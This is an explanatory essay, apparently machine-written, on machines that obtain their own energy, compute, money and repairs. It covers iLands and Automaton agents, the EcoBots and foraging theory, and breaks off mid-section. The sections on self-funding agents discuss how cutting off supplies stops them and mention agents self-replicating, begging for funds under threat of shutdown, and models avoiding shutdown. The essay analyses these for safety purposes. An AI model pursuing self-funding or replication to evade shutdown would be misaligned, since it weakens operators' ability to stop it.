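# Machines that secure their own power, compute and money: when they become hard to shut down, and how to test for it

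## What it means for a machine to sustain itself

A self-sustaining machine obtains for itself the energy, computing power, money and upkeep it needs to keep running. Most machines depend on people to charge the battery, pay the server bill or replace worn parts, and eventually stop without that help. The idea of a machine that supplies itself goes back at least to 1961, when the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot on a distant planet that digs for uranium and feeds on a fungus growing there. Engineers have since built robots that gather some of their own energy, and in the past few years developers have built software that earns money online and spends it on the computers it runs on. AI safety researchers are interested in such machines because cutting off supplies is an ordinary way to stop a machine, and it works less well on one that finds its own.

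*EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot with an artificial digestive system. It is designed to collect food and water from its surroundings, digest the food and expel the waste. Its power comes from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons that flow as current. The robot ran on sludge for seven days before a mechanical part failed and a person had to intervene.

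The software counterpart is an AI agent, an AI model that chooses a series of actions toward a goal and carries them out with tools. iLands, a platform on which people create such agents, counted 77,508 active ones on 23 October 2026. Each holds a balance of what the platform calls tokens. Kaixin Tang, the founder, said in a statement reposted by Smith (2026) that 1,000 tokens correspond to roughly one dollar of computing, that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, and that the average agent spends about 230 a day. At that rate the starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days. An agent at zero goes dormant until its balance recovers.

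So the agents look for customers. Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that they send unsolicited emails offering services such as fact-checking an article for $20. According to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the agents sell to pay for their own tokens, not to enrich their creators. A few have found buyers. The company's site lists $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, which would pay for more than three months of running at the average rate. But Tang also wrote that the company covers much of the computing cost itself, so a positive balance doesn't prove that an agent covers its own costs.

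### A definition

EcoBot-III obtained its own energy but did not repair itself. An iLands agent may be able to pay its bill only because someone else has kept the bill low. A usable definition has to account for both shortfalls. A system is self-sustaining over a stated period and in a stated environment if it obtains, by its own actions, at least as much of each resource it needs as it uses. The relevant resources are energy, computing power, money and repair, though few systems need all four.

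The condition has two parts. For any one resource, let *r* be the reserve at the start, *a*(*t*) the amount the system has obtained by time *t*, and *u*(*t*) the amount it has used. Over the whole period *T*, intake must cover use:

*a*(*T*) ≥ *u*(*T*)

And at every moment along the way something must remain in the store:

*r* + *a*(*t*) − *u*(*t*) > 0

The requirement on total intake rules out machines that would qualify only because they have a big enough battery, and the requirement on the store rules out a solar robot that collects plenty of energy over a week but runs flat on the first night.

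*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a textbook chapter by Pfeifer and Scheier that takes Toda's robot as its model, defines self-sufficiency in much the same way, as an agent's ability to sustain itself over extended periods. It also defines a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid irrecoverable deficits, including deficits of work. A robot that collects soda cans, for example, may spend so long at its charging station that more cans pile up than it can ever clear. The definition used here doesn't count undone work, since a robot with a hopeless backlog still runs. For a system that works for pay, the difference is small, because undone work soon leads to lost income. The chapter sensibly recommends assessing self-sufficiency over a full cycle of the environment, usually a day and a night, because a machine that ends each cycle with a small deficit will probably fall further behind in the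 next.

Obtaining something "by its own actions" includes buying it. A repair counts if the agent hires the technician with money it has earned, but not if its owner sends the technician.

### Models, weights and compute

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI model as a computer program, often learned automatically from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Learning produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for download. Developers of closed models keep it, and customers send text to the company's computers and pay for the reply. An agent built on a closed model therefore never has the weights. It consists of instructions, stored notes, some ordinary code and a paid connection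 to the model.

Compute means processing time on computer chips. Agents mostly rent it through a cloud account, which lets a customer start machines owned by a provider such as Amazon or Google and be billed for them. The provider can suspend the account. One agent may therefore depend on a model company, a cloud provider and a payment service, and it needs money to buy all its other resources. Robots are harder to sustain in this respect, because a robot can't exchange the charge in its battery for replacement parts.

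### Four things that self-sustenance is not

People most often confuse a machine's ability to sustain itself with its ability to act without instructions, partly because they use the word "autonomy" for both. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct external guidance. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition of autonomy in artificial life or the cognitive sciences, and remarked that engineers often use the word for self-sufficiency. A machine can have either ability without the other. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity drew their power from sunlight but drove where controllers in California sent them, while a self-driving taxi drives itself through traffic but may still need depot staff to plug it in. When roboticists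 mean only that a robot collects and manages its own energy, "energetic autonomy" is the clearer term.

A system resists shutdown when it acts to prevent people from stopping it, for instance by disabling a switch or hiding a running program. It can do this even if its operator pays all its bills, and a system that funds itself can still have a working off switch. Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software for agents that buy their own compute, has a built-in stop. As an agent's balance falls, it moves to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and at zero it halts. An agent that asks for money under such a rule is still following it, so the emails that Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, in which iLands agents asked for $20 and warned of shutdown without it, are less like resistance than they appear. Self-funding and resistance are still related.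 Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, found it worrying that Automaton makes survival the design goal, given how far some models already go to avoid being turned off.

An agent that can pay for itself cannot necessarily copy itself to new machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates the two abilities in its four levels of agents. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts and compute. At level 2, the agent's expected income covers its running costs, which is the break-even condition, but it still runs on one host, and shutting down that host disables it however much money it has. Only at level 3 can it set itself up on new machines, and at level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code. The paper uses the term "self-sovereign agent" for a system with all of these abilities, which is a much stronger requirement than being self-sustaining.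 Each copy also needs its own compute, so an agent that only just breaks even cannot afford a second copy unless that copy finds customers too.

An agent that uses a lot of resources can look independent even when its sponsor supplies everything it needs. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, by Bottleneck Labs, describes how the company gave an agent called Saul a small iPhone app to run, along with a computer, unlimited use of the model and $350 in working capital. In 24 hours Saul made 1,129 tool calls and read more than 320 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). It brought in no new revenue and had $250.50 of its capital left.

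### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a system can do when it tries. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Opportunity is what its surroundings allow, including the accounts, tools, permissions and money within its reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the first two as separate conditions for loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups capability and propensity as "intrinsic" factors and cites earlier work on the extrinsic ones, which are permissions, affordances (the actions open to a system) and deployment context.

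One piece of evidence rarely bears on capability, opportunity and propensity all at once. Saul's zero revenue is evidence against its capability, at least over a single day with a single app. Bottleneck Labs supplied the opportunity by providing the bank account and the computer. The run shows very little about propensity, because the prompt told the agent to grow the business as much as possible.

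The iLands emails are harder to interpret. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University who works on AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 in a week, most of them asking for money in some form. Tang replied that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no person orchestrating them. But the platform had given its agents a way to send email and a balance that falls every day, which comes close to an instruction to find customers. The emails are therefore better evidence of what agents do under that pressure than of a propensity to seek funds without it.

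### Hard cases

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its dock recharges itself. Pfeifer and Scheier don't count a robot that runs off a power cable as self-sustaining, but their main example is one that drives to a charging station and plugs itself in. Whether the cleaner sustains itself depends on its environment. In a flat with a live socket, it meets its energy needs from day to day. It does not replace its own brushes, so it cannot keep itself in repair over a few years. The household can stop it by unplugging the dock, and the electricity company can stop it by cutting off the supply.

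In a sunny place, a solar weather station collects more energy over a full year than its instruments use. It needs no money, and nobody can cut off its supply of sunlight. Until a part breaks or dirt covers the panel, it meets the definition more fully than most iLands agents do. It counts as self-sustaining even though a fixed panel performs no action, because how cleverly a machine collects energy has no bearing on whether it keeps running. Anyone who can reach the station can still turn it off by pulling out a cable, and it is harmless because it can only measure the weather.

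An agent whose wallet refills from its operator's card does not sustain itself, however long it runs. Running Unattended is a business run by an AI. Its operator opened the accounts and gave it a prepaid card with $100 on it. By the end of the second day, the business had earned nothing and was running on its reserve. If the operator topped up the card whenever it ran low, the agent could run for years, but the operator could stop it by no longer adding money, and the card issuer could stop it by blocking the card. Telling gifts from earnings requires a record of where each payment came from. Conway Research, for example, includes a command that lets an Automaton's creator send it money, and a dollar from the creator keeps the agent running exactly as long as a dollar from a customer.

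A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine through security flaws, uses the machines' compute and electricity without their owners' knowledge. It needs no money, and it needs no repair because new copies replace lost ones. It meets the definition of self-sustaining as long as vulnerable machines remain, since the definition doesn't require resources to be obtained honestly. Copying and self-sustenance are easy enough to tell apart in an agent that rents a server, but a worm sustains itself by copying, so the distinction mostly disappears. No single supplier can cut the worm off. Each owner can clean one machine, and the maker of the flawed software can issue a fix, which helps where people install it. A typical worm can't adapt to a fix. Qu and colleagues describe traditional malware as typically static, and worry that a self-sovereign agent could refine its methods as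 it observed the results.

A firm sells goods and uses the proceeds to buy power, computers, repairs and labour. If its employees count as parts of it, a solvent firm is the clearest self-sustaining system of the five, and some have lasted for centuries. Customers and lenders can cut off its money, and a court can wind it up because it has a legal identity, assets in known accounts and directors who must answer to a judge. Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality on the corporate model, which would create a definite entity to sue or fine. They warn that full personhood could let people escape their own liability. If the system in question is only the firm's software, it does not sustain itself, because the employees are then outside suppliers who can stop working.

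### Why this is a safety property

Withholding supplies differs from most ways of stopping a machine because it requires no action. An operator who dies, loses interest or never notices that something is wrong will at some point stop paying, and an agent that depends on those payments will then stop too. An agent whose income covers its costs keeps running until somebody decides to stop it, and that person has to know that it exists, find out where it runs and have authority over that machine. Self-sustenance weakens this means of control but leaves others in place. For example, a cloud provider can still switch off the server of an agent that has plenty of money.

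Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related objection to Automaton. According to Christopher, Buterin thinks agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI" are a step in the wrong direction. The developer Nader Dabit replied that progress in cryptocurrency has mostly come from people who released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. That may be a good reason to run the experiment, but it does not address Buterin's objection about oversight.

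The loss hardly matters for the weather station, but it could matter a good deal for an agent that can write software, send email and hire people. Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree. Pfeifer and Scheier hold that no agent is totally autonomous, and similarly a system may supply itself with one resource or several, for a week or for years, in one building or almost anywhere. It may also meet only part of its need for a resource. An agent that earns sixty cents for every dollar it spends will last two and a half times as long on the same reserve as one that earns nothing, so an operator who stops paying must wait that much longer for it to halt.

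## Robots that collect their own energy

In 1948 and 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, that returned to a lighted hutch to recharge. The tortoises, as they became known for their shells and slow pace, depended entirely on the hutch for energy. Later robots have run on sunlight and wind, which nobody has to supply. A few have digested sewage or dead flies, but they got very little energy from them.

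### Returning to a charger

*An Imitation of Life* (Walter, 1950) described the tortoises in Scientific American. Each had a photocell, a touch sensor, two motors and two vacuum tubes. A tortoise moved toward moderate light, but the level that attracted it depended on its battery charge, so a bright lamp repelled a fully charged tortoise and attracted one that was running down. The charging hutch was lit by a bright lamp. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*, the machines moved around near the lamp until their batteries ran low and then went in. They didn't need a map or have to calculate how much charge was left.

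In the 1960s, engineers at Johns Hopkins University built the "Beast", a machine that could recharge from more than one source. It wandered the laboratory's white corridors looking for black wall outlets, and plugged itself in when it found one. It had no computer, only dozens of transistors. To cut off its energy, someone would have had to turn off the power to the whole corridor, whereas unplugging a single hutch would have been enough to stop a robot tortoise from recharging.

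Humanoid robots in factories now change their own batteries. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 was the first humanoid to do so and takes under three minutes per swap. Recharging takes up to 90 minutes, according to heise online's *Working 24/7*, so the robot pulls the empty pack out of its back, leaves it in a rack to charge and takes a full one. Boston Dynamics (2026) says its Atlas robot runs for four hours on a charge, or two with heavy lifting, and needs three minutes to swap batteries and an hour and a half to recharge them. One spare set can therefore be ready before the set in use runs out, and Atlas spends less than 3% of its time on swaps, not counting the walk to the charger.

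Several newer robots follow the same plan. Gonzales (2026) described in *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* a heavy-duty robot that changes its own battery and already moves materials on production lines at the battery maker CATL. UBTECH's next model, the Walker S3, also runs for up to eight hours and stays on during a battery change, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* that Samsung may show a humanoid in early 2027 that swaps two packs in ten minutes. Most of these figures come from the manufacturers, and some customers are still testing the robots. Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy Walker S2s but called the collaboration an "early concept testing phase", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

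These robots are no more independent for energy than the tortoises. Changing batteries lets a robot work for more of the day, but its power still comes from the site's mains, and it now also needs a rack and spare packs.

### Sun and wind

Solar robots don't need to be plugged in. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reported that the Mars rover Opportunity had driven more than 30 km, over 50 times the distance its mission called for. It operated until 2018, when a dust storm blocked its sunlight. Its panels let it work for a very long time, but only at a very slow pace. By comparison, the same article noted, the crew of Apollo 17 covered more than 34 km on the Moon in three days.

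A second source of energy helps a robot keep running when the first one fails. NASA and Carnegie Mellon University planned a rover called LORAX that would survey microbes on the Antarctic ice for a month without human help, powered by solar panels on its shell and a small wind turbine. In 2005 a working model, Nomad, drove more than 14 km on a frozen lake in New Hampshire without human guidance and returned to its starting point. The turbine also worked, although this test was much milder than a month in Antarctica would be.

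A group at what is now the Bristol Robotics Laboratory began building robots that get their energy by eating, with sewers, mines and deep water in mind. Sunlight doesn't reach these places, and there is often little wind.

### How a microbial fuel cell works

The Bristol robots get their electricity from microbial fuel cells. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, describe a cell with two compartments and a membrane between them. Bacteria live in the first compartment, where there is no oxygen. They break down food for their own use and in doing so release electrons and protons (hydrogen ions). If the food is glucose and the bacteria break it down completely, the reaction is:

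C₆H₁₂O₆ + 6 H₂O → 6 CO₂ + 24 H⁺ + 24 e⁻

The electrons then have to get from the bacteria to an electrode, the anode. In the earliest cells, a dye such as methylene blue carried them across, but such dyes break down after three or four weeks and can be toxic. Some bacteria make their own carrier, sulphide, from sulphate in their surroundings. Others, such as *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, settle on the electrode and pass electrons to it directly.

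From the anode the electrons flow through a wire to a second electrode, the cathode. This flow is the current that runs the robot. The protons cross the membrane and meet the electrons at the cathode, where both combine with oxygen from the air to form water:

6 O₂ + 24 H⁺ + 24 e⁻ → 12 H₂O

A liquid called ferricyanide can replace oxygen. In the Bristol tests it gave about twice the power at first, but it gets used up, and after a week the cells with air cathodes were doing better. A person also has to supply the ferricyanide, whereas a robot can find air almost anywhere.

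The method produces little power. A cell in Melhuish and colleagues' robot produced about 20 microwatts on average, so powering a one-watt lamp would take 50,000 of them. The robot therefore stores charge in capacitors until it has enough for a short burst of activity, then waits while they recharge.

### From SlugBot to EcoBot-III

The group's first attempt, a 2000 prototype called SlugBot, hunted slugs with a detector and a grabbing arm. It had no microbial fuel cells on board. edie's *Sugar and slugs power robot fuel cells* describes a plan for the robot to carry the slugs to a separate digester, which would turn them into biogas for a methane fuel cell that would charge its batteries. SlugBot caught slugs well enough, but according to The Engineer, the system was never going to produce enough energy to keep it running.

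Around the same time, Stuart Wilkinson of the University of South Florida built a robot he called a gastrobot, which ran on sugar and bacteria. According to the review *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*, it needed about 18 hours of feeding for 15 minutes of movement and relied on a bank of nickel-cadmium batteries. EcoBot-I had no battery. In *Energetically Autonomous Robots*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman report that it moved towards light with sugar as its only fuel, and that each of its cells produced a few tens of microwatts. In the tests behind its design, a cell ran for one day, and later changes to the solution extended that to ten. EcoBot-I still depended on a dye and on ferricyanide, and its own waste products eventually poisoned it.

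EcoBot-II could run on unrefined food. It weighed 780 grams and carried eight fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. Each time its capacitors filled, it rolled a centimetre or two towards a light, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. Melhuish and colleagues timed it over 50 cm on several foods, then let it run until its energy ran out on eight dead houseflies, one in each cell. The powers and speeds below are calculated from their figures.

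| Fuel and cathode | Energy in the food | Energy delivered | Time | Average power | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, air | 3,400 J | 2.43 J | 15.3 h | 44 µW | 3.3 cm/h |
| Rotten peach, air | 330 J | 2.43 J | 7.7 h | 88 µW | 6.5 cm/h |
| Flies, air | 676 J | 2.67 J | 6.2 h | 120 µW | 8.1 cm/h |
| Flies, ferricyanide | 701 J | 2.55 J | 2.2 h | 320 µW | 23 cm/h |
| Flies, air, run to exhaustion | 701 J | 9.5 J | 264 h | 10 µW | 0.8 cm/h |

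In the long trial, the robot covered about 2 metres in 11 days and used 1.35% of the energy in the flies. The paper also states that it moved about every 14 minutes for 12 days. That can't be an average, because the 150 recorded moves over 264 hours come to one every 106 minutes. People put in the flies, moistened the cathodes and topped up the water. The robot could not catch its food or get rid of its waste.

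EcoBot-III, a robot with an artificial gut, fed itself and expelled its own waste. It moved along a steel track in a heated enclosure, between a supply of wastewater for food and a supply of tap water. A stomach stirred and digested the food, a pump sent the liquid to 48 small fuel cells in two tiers, and the overflow recirculated. Once a day, another pump squeezed out the solid waste. *The Engineer* gives the output of each cell as "50W", evidently a misprint for 50 microwatts, which would make the total about 2.4 milliwatts. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that the robot extracted only 1% of the chemical energy in its food.

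The review *Microbial fuel cells* calls EcoBot-III the first self-sustainable robot of this kind. The description is fair for energy and water over seven days in its enclosure. But until a pump broke, the robot used almost all its energy to gather more food and had almost none left for other work.

Its builders planned a stricter test for a successor, EcoBot-IV. They would put the robot in a closed arena with maggots, let the maggots hatch into flies, and calculate how long the robot could run on the energy it started with. If it ran longer than that, the extra energy would have to come from flies it had caught. This is a good way to tell self-supply from a large reserve, and it would work for other machines too.

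More recent work has focused on components and new sources of power. Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2016), in *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots*, designed a soft mouth and stomach for swimming robots that would feed on organic matter in the water. *Becoming Sustainable, The New Frontier in Soft Robotics* finds microbial fuel cells too weak for strong electric motors and suggests pairing them with soft or lightweight robots. A 2026 review of fungi as a power source, *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism*, still lists the lack of a long-lasting renewable power supply as a central obstacle for very small robots.

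### EATR and burning plants

An American project aimed to get much more power from plants by burning them. Robotic Technology Inc. developed the concept, called the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), between 2003 and 2009 with Cyclone Power Technologies and a centre at the University of Maryland. DARPA, the US military's research agency, backed the work. The vehicle was meant to recognise suitable vegetation, gather it and burn it to run a small steam engine, which would move the vehicle and charge the batteries for its sensors and arms. The engine could also run on petrol, kerosene or cooking oil. The developers expected the vehicle to drive 100 miles (161 km) on 150 pounds (68 kg) of vegetation.

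In July 2009 rumours spread that EATR would feed on the dead. The companies answered that it was vegetarian and that its sensors could tell materials apart, though their project overview had listed chicken fat as a possible fuel. Cyclone built a steam engine, but there is no public record of a complete vehicle that foraged for its fuel, so the 100-mile figure is a projection. EATR is therefore weaker evidence of what is possible than EcoBot-III, even though a working version would have been far more powerful.

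### The energy balance

Whether a foraging robot can keep going depends on what it gains and spends on each trip. Let *G* be the usable energy it gets from the food it brings in, *c* the energy it spends per metre of travel, *d* the distance there and back, *H* the energy it spends on handling the food (catching, pumping, getting rid of waste), *P* the power it draws just to stay on, and *t* the length of the trip, including digestion. The net energy from the trip is:

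*E* = *G* − *cd* − *H* − *Pt*

The robot meets its own energy needs if *E* averages zero or more over many trips and its energy store lasts through the bad ones. When to leave one food source for another is a separate question, studied in foraging theory.

EcoBot-II's long run supplies most of the numbers. Eight flies yielded 9.5 joules, so one fly is worth about 1.2 J. The robot spent the 9.5 J on 2 metres of movement, along with its temperature readings and radio messages, so *c* is about 4.75 J per metre. *H* was zero because people loaded the flies. *P* can be left out, since the 9.5 J appears to count only the energy released in each burst, after any losses while the robot waited. The balance for one fly is then:

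*E* = 1.19 − 4.75*d*

This reaches zero at *d* = 0.25 metres. Even if catching a fly took no energy, a robot like EcoBot-II would have to find one for every 25 cm it travelled, including the return journey. If catching and swallowing the fly took half a joule, the limit would drop to about 14 cm.

More efficient fuel cells would help a great deal. In bench tests, single cells converted 15.9% of the energy in flies into electricity over 27 days, more than ten times the robot's efficiency. At that rate, one fly would yield 13.9 J, enough for the robot to travel nearly 3 metres. Reducing the distance to food would also help. EcoBot-III had its food at fixed points on a short track. Its designers also intended it to attract flies with pheromones and ultraviolet light, which would bring the travel distance *d* close to zero but require energy to run the lamp.

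EATR's projected figures imply that it would have had to gather at least 0.42 kg of vegetation for every kilometre it drove, plus whatever it burned while searching, cutting and loading. That may be easy in thick grass, but it probably isn't in a desert or a city.

### Robots that replace their own parts

EcoBot-III still had food when a broken pump ended its run. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) addressed mechanical failure with robots that can take in new parts and shed broken ones. The robots are built from Truss Links, which are motorised bars with their own batteries and a magnetic connector at each end. Each link weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 cm.

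A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. Three can form a triangle, which can steer, and six can fold into a tetrahedron. If the tetrahedron picks up a seventh link and uses it as a walking stick, it moves about two thirds faster down a gentle slope. A link whose battery runs low pulls in its magnets and lets go. In one test, a tetrahedron latched on to a fresh link, dropped the "dead" one it had been using as a stick, toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the replacement. The exchange took just over three minutes.

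But a person controlled the links from a keyboard in every physical experiment. Folding the flat shape into a tetrahedron was especially hard, and the team spent 37 attempts adjusting the course and learning to steer. To see what could happen without a person, they ran 2,000 simulations in which the links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-link shape formed in 44.3% of the runs. The tetrahedron, the shape that can replace a lost part, never formed, so the team overstates the result when they conclude that links could "grow" on their own even by acting at random.

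Someone must also supply the links, which each cost more than $200 in materials and arrive finished, with charged batteries. Under Wyder and colleagues' definition, a robot metabolism may take in outside energy and material only as robots or robot parts. So a robot of this kind can repair itself for as long as someone keeps making links, charging them and leaving them within reach. Wyder and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to maintain the growing number of robots by hand. They may be right, but their experiments cover only the last step of a repair, when the spare part is already on the floor.

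### What people still supply, and how they can stop these robots

None of these robots can make its own parts. The EcoBots feed their bacteria on waste, but their electrodes, membranes, pumps and motors come from suppliers. A solar robot needs manufactured panels, and a battery-changing humanoid needs new packs when the old ones wear out. Boston Dynamics says any of Atlas's limbs can be replaced on site in under five minutes, but it expects trained maintenance staff to replace them. A robot that can change its own battery might well learn to change another robot's arm, but a factory would still have to make the arm.

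These needs limit how long a robot can last, but leaving them unmet stops it slowly. Opportunity ran for more than 14 years without spare parts. Cutting off the power works faster on robots that use a charger. If someone unplugs the rack and takes away the charged packs, an Atlas can still work for up to four hours and a Galbot S1 for up to eight. A robot that collects its own energy may have no charger to unplug.

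People can still usually stop such a robot by hand, because collecting its own energy doesn't make it fast, strong or hard to find. EcoBot-II weighed less than a bag of sugar and moved a few centimetres an hour, so anyone could pick it up and disconnect its cells. The humanoids are much stronger, but the Walker S2 has an emergency stop button, according to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*, and Atlas pauses when a person comes near and accepts commands from a tablet.

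All of these methods require someone to reach the robot or send it a signal that it obeys. Opportunity was out of physical reach, but its controllers could command it by radio. The Bristol group has talked of robots that would roam the sewers, clearing blockages and getting their energy from what they found there. If one of those stopped responding to radio commands, someone would have to go down and look for it, and it would not run out of fuel during the search.

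## What foraging theory says about seeking resources

Foraging theory, a branch of biology, models how an animal that lives on scattered food chooses what to eat, how long to stay in one place and how much risk to take. A robot that hunts flies has to make the same choices, and so does a software agent that looks for paying work.

Biologists usually start by assuming that a foraging animal maximises something, such as its net energy intake per minute or its chance of surviving the night. They calculate which behaviour would achieve that and compare it with what real animals do. The assumption rests on natural selection. As Wawerla (2010) explains in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, a species that foraged badly should have lost out to one that foraged better. Robots and software agents have not gone through this selection, so the theory can show what would work well for them but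 not, by itself, what they will do.

### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes, and a patch yields less as an animal empties it. An animal that stays too long wastes time on the last few berries, and one that leaves too early spends most of its day travelling. The marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov worked out in 1976, gives the best moment to leave.

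Let *g*(*t*) be the net energy an animal has gained after *t* minutes in a patch, and let *T* be the travel time to the next one. If all patches are alike, the average gain per minute over a full round of travelling and feeding is:

*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*)

At the best value of *t*, the derivative of *R* is zero:

[*g*′(*t*)(*T* + *t*) − *g*(*t*)] / (*T* + *t*)² = 0

This gives the theorem:

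*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*T* + *t*)

The left side is the patch's yield per minute at that moment, and the right side is the average for the whole round. The animal should leave when the current yield has fallen to the average. If travel uses a lot of energy, that energy has to be subtracted from *g*(*t*) on the right.

For a worked example, take *g*(*t*) = *Gt*/(*t* + *h*), where *G* is all the food in the patch and *h* is the time it takes to find half of it. The derivative is *Gh*/(*t* + *h*)². Putting both into the theorem and cancelling leaves *h*(*T* + *t*) = *t*(*t* + *h*), so *t*² = *hT* and the best stay is:

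*t*\* = √(*hT*)

With *h* = 4 minutes, an animal whose next patch is 9 minutes away should stay 6 minutes and take 60% of the food. If the next patch is 36 minutes away, it should stay 12 minutes and take 75%. At a travel time of 9 minutes, an animal that stays half or twice as long as it should loses only about a tenth of its average intake.

### Which food to take

While a forager handles one item it can't search for another, so eating poor food uses up time in which it might have found something better. Suppose it meets λ₁ good items per minute of searching, and each yields *e*₁ units of energy and takes *m*₁ minutes to handle. A poor item yields *e*₂ units in *m*₂ minutes. The forager should take poor items only if they yield more per minute than it would get by ignoring them:

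*e*₂/*m*₂ > λ₁*e*₁ / (1 + λ₁*m*₁)

Suppose a forager finds a good item after every 8 minutes of searching, and the item takes 2 minutes to eat and yields 10 units. Eating only good items, the forager gains 10 units every 10 minutes, or 1 per minute. A poor item that yields 3 units and takes 4 minutes to eat gives only 0.75 per minute, so the forager should leave it. If it met a poor item every minute of searching and ate them all along with the good ones, its intake would fall to 0.81 per minute. But if good items took 18 minutes to find, eating only those would yield 0.5 per minute, and the poor ones would be worth eating.

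Under this prey-choice rule, whether a forager should eat the poor food depends on how common the good food is, not on how common the poor food is. The forager should either always take a given kind of food or never take it.

### How the two rules did in tests

Both rules predict the direction of animals' behaviour much better than the exact amounts. Stephens (1990) reviewed the evidence in *Foraging Theory*. He and John Krebs had found only 11 clear quantitative matches in 125 studies, though about 64% of the studies were not designed to test exact figures. The all-or-nothing prediction consistently failed. Tests of whether the abundance of the poor food matters gave mixed results.

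The theory's main qualitative predictions held up well. In almost every study that checked, animals stayed longer in a patch when the next one was farther away. One of the theory's harshest critics found that animals preferred food that yielded more energy per minute of handling in over 75% of the relevant studies. Even Stephens, who had co-written the standard book on the subject, retreated from the claim that foragers maximise their long-term average rate of food intake. He concluded more modestly that they tend to choose options that give more food in less time.

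### Taking risks to survive

One reason for his retreat was that an average leaves out risk. A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to last until morning. If it falls slightly short it dies, and a large surplus does it little extra good. In 1981 Stephens modelled a bird that tries to minimise its chance of falling short. If its energy at dusk follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs *q* units, the chance of a shortfall is:

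*P* = Φ((*q* − μ)/σ)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. Suppose the bird can choose between a steady food source, with a mean of 9 units and a standard deviation of 1, and an erratic one, with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4.

| Units needed | Chance of shortfall, steady source | Chance of shortfall, erratic source | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
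| 7 | 2% | 40% | Steady |
| 9.2 | 58% | 62% | Steady |
| 9.33 | 63% | 63% | Equal |
| 10 | 84% | 69% | Erratic |

When the bird needs 10 units, the more variable source is the better choice despite its lower mean, because it gives the bird a reasonable chance of getting enough. The row for 9.2 units shows that expecting to fall short isn't enough reason to gamble, because the more variable source also has the lower mean. When the two means are equal, the result simplifies to the energy-budget rule, which is to choose the less variable source if the expected intake covers the need and the more variable one if it doesn't.

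Thomas Caraco and colleagues had already seen this pattern in yellow-eyed juncos, a small North American songbird. Stephens reports that birds getting enough food preferred a certain reward, while birds not getting enough preferred a variable one. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) cites two later reviews that found weak experimental support for the pattern overall, but notes that the experiments that failed to find it tended to involve larger species. A larger animal can usually survive a hungry night, so under the rule it has less reason to gamble. *Risk-sensitive foraging*, an analysis of published experiments, found that animals' responses also depended on how much the reward varied relative to its mean, at least in nectar feeders.

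Lim and colleagues propose a gradual version of the rule, in which the pressure to choose correctly is strong only near the survival threshold. In one example, a bird needs 1 unit of food and chooses between a certain reward and a variable one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.33. If the mean is 1.1, the variable reward leaves the bird short 38% of the time. That falls to about 6% if the mean is 1.5 and close to zero if it is 2.3. A well-fed bird therefore loses almost nothing by choosing the variable reward. The choice also matters little for a bird so far below the threshold that no gamble is likely to save it. The gradual version fits the mixed evidence better than the original rule, but it is harder to refute, because indifference to risk counts against it only near the threshold.

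Trying to survive and trying to maximise intake can also produce the same behaviour. Stephens and Charnov (1982) suggested in *Optimal foraging* that the mean and variance of food may be related in nature in ways that give the two aims similar solutions. An observer who sees a forager take the richest food therefore can't tell which aim it has. The two aims lead to different choices most clearly when even the richest option provides too little to live on.

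### Robots that work, search and refuel

A working robot must also divide its time between earning and refuelling. *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (McFarland and Spier, 1997) describes a cycle of work, finding fuel and refuelling. Wawerla explains the idea with a robot that has to buy its energy. The robot earns money and uses charge while it works, uses more charge without earning while it looks for a charger, and buys energy when it gets there.

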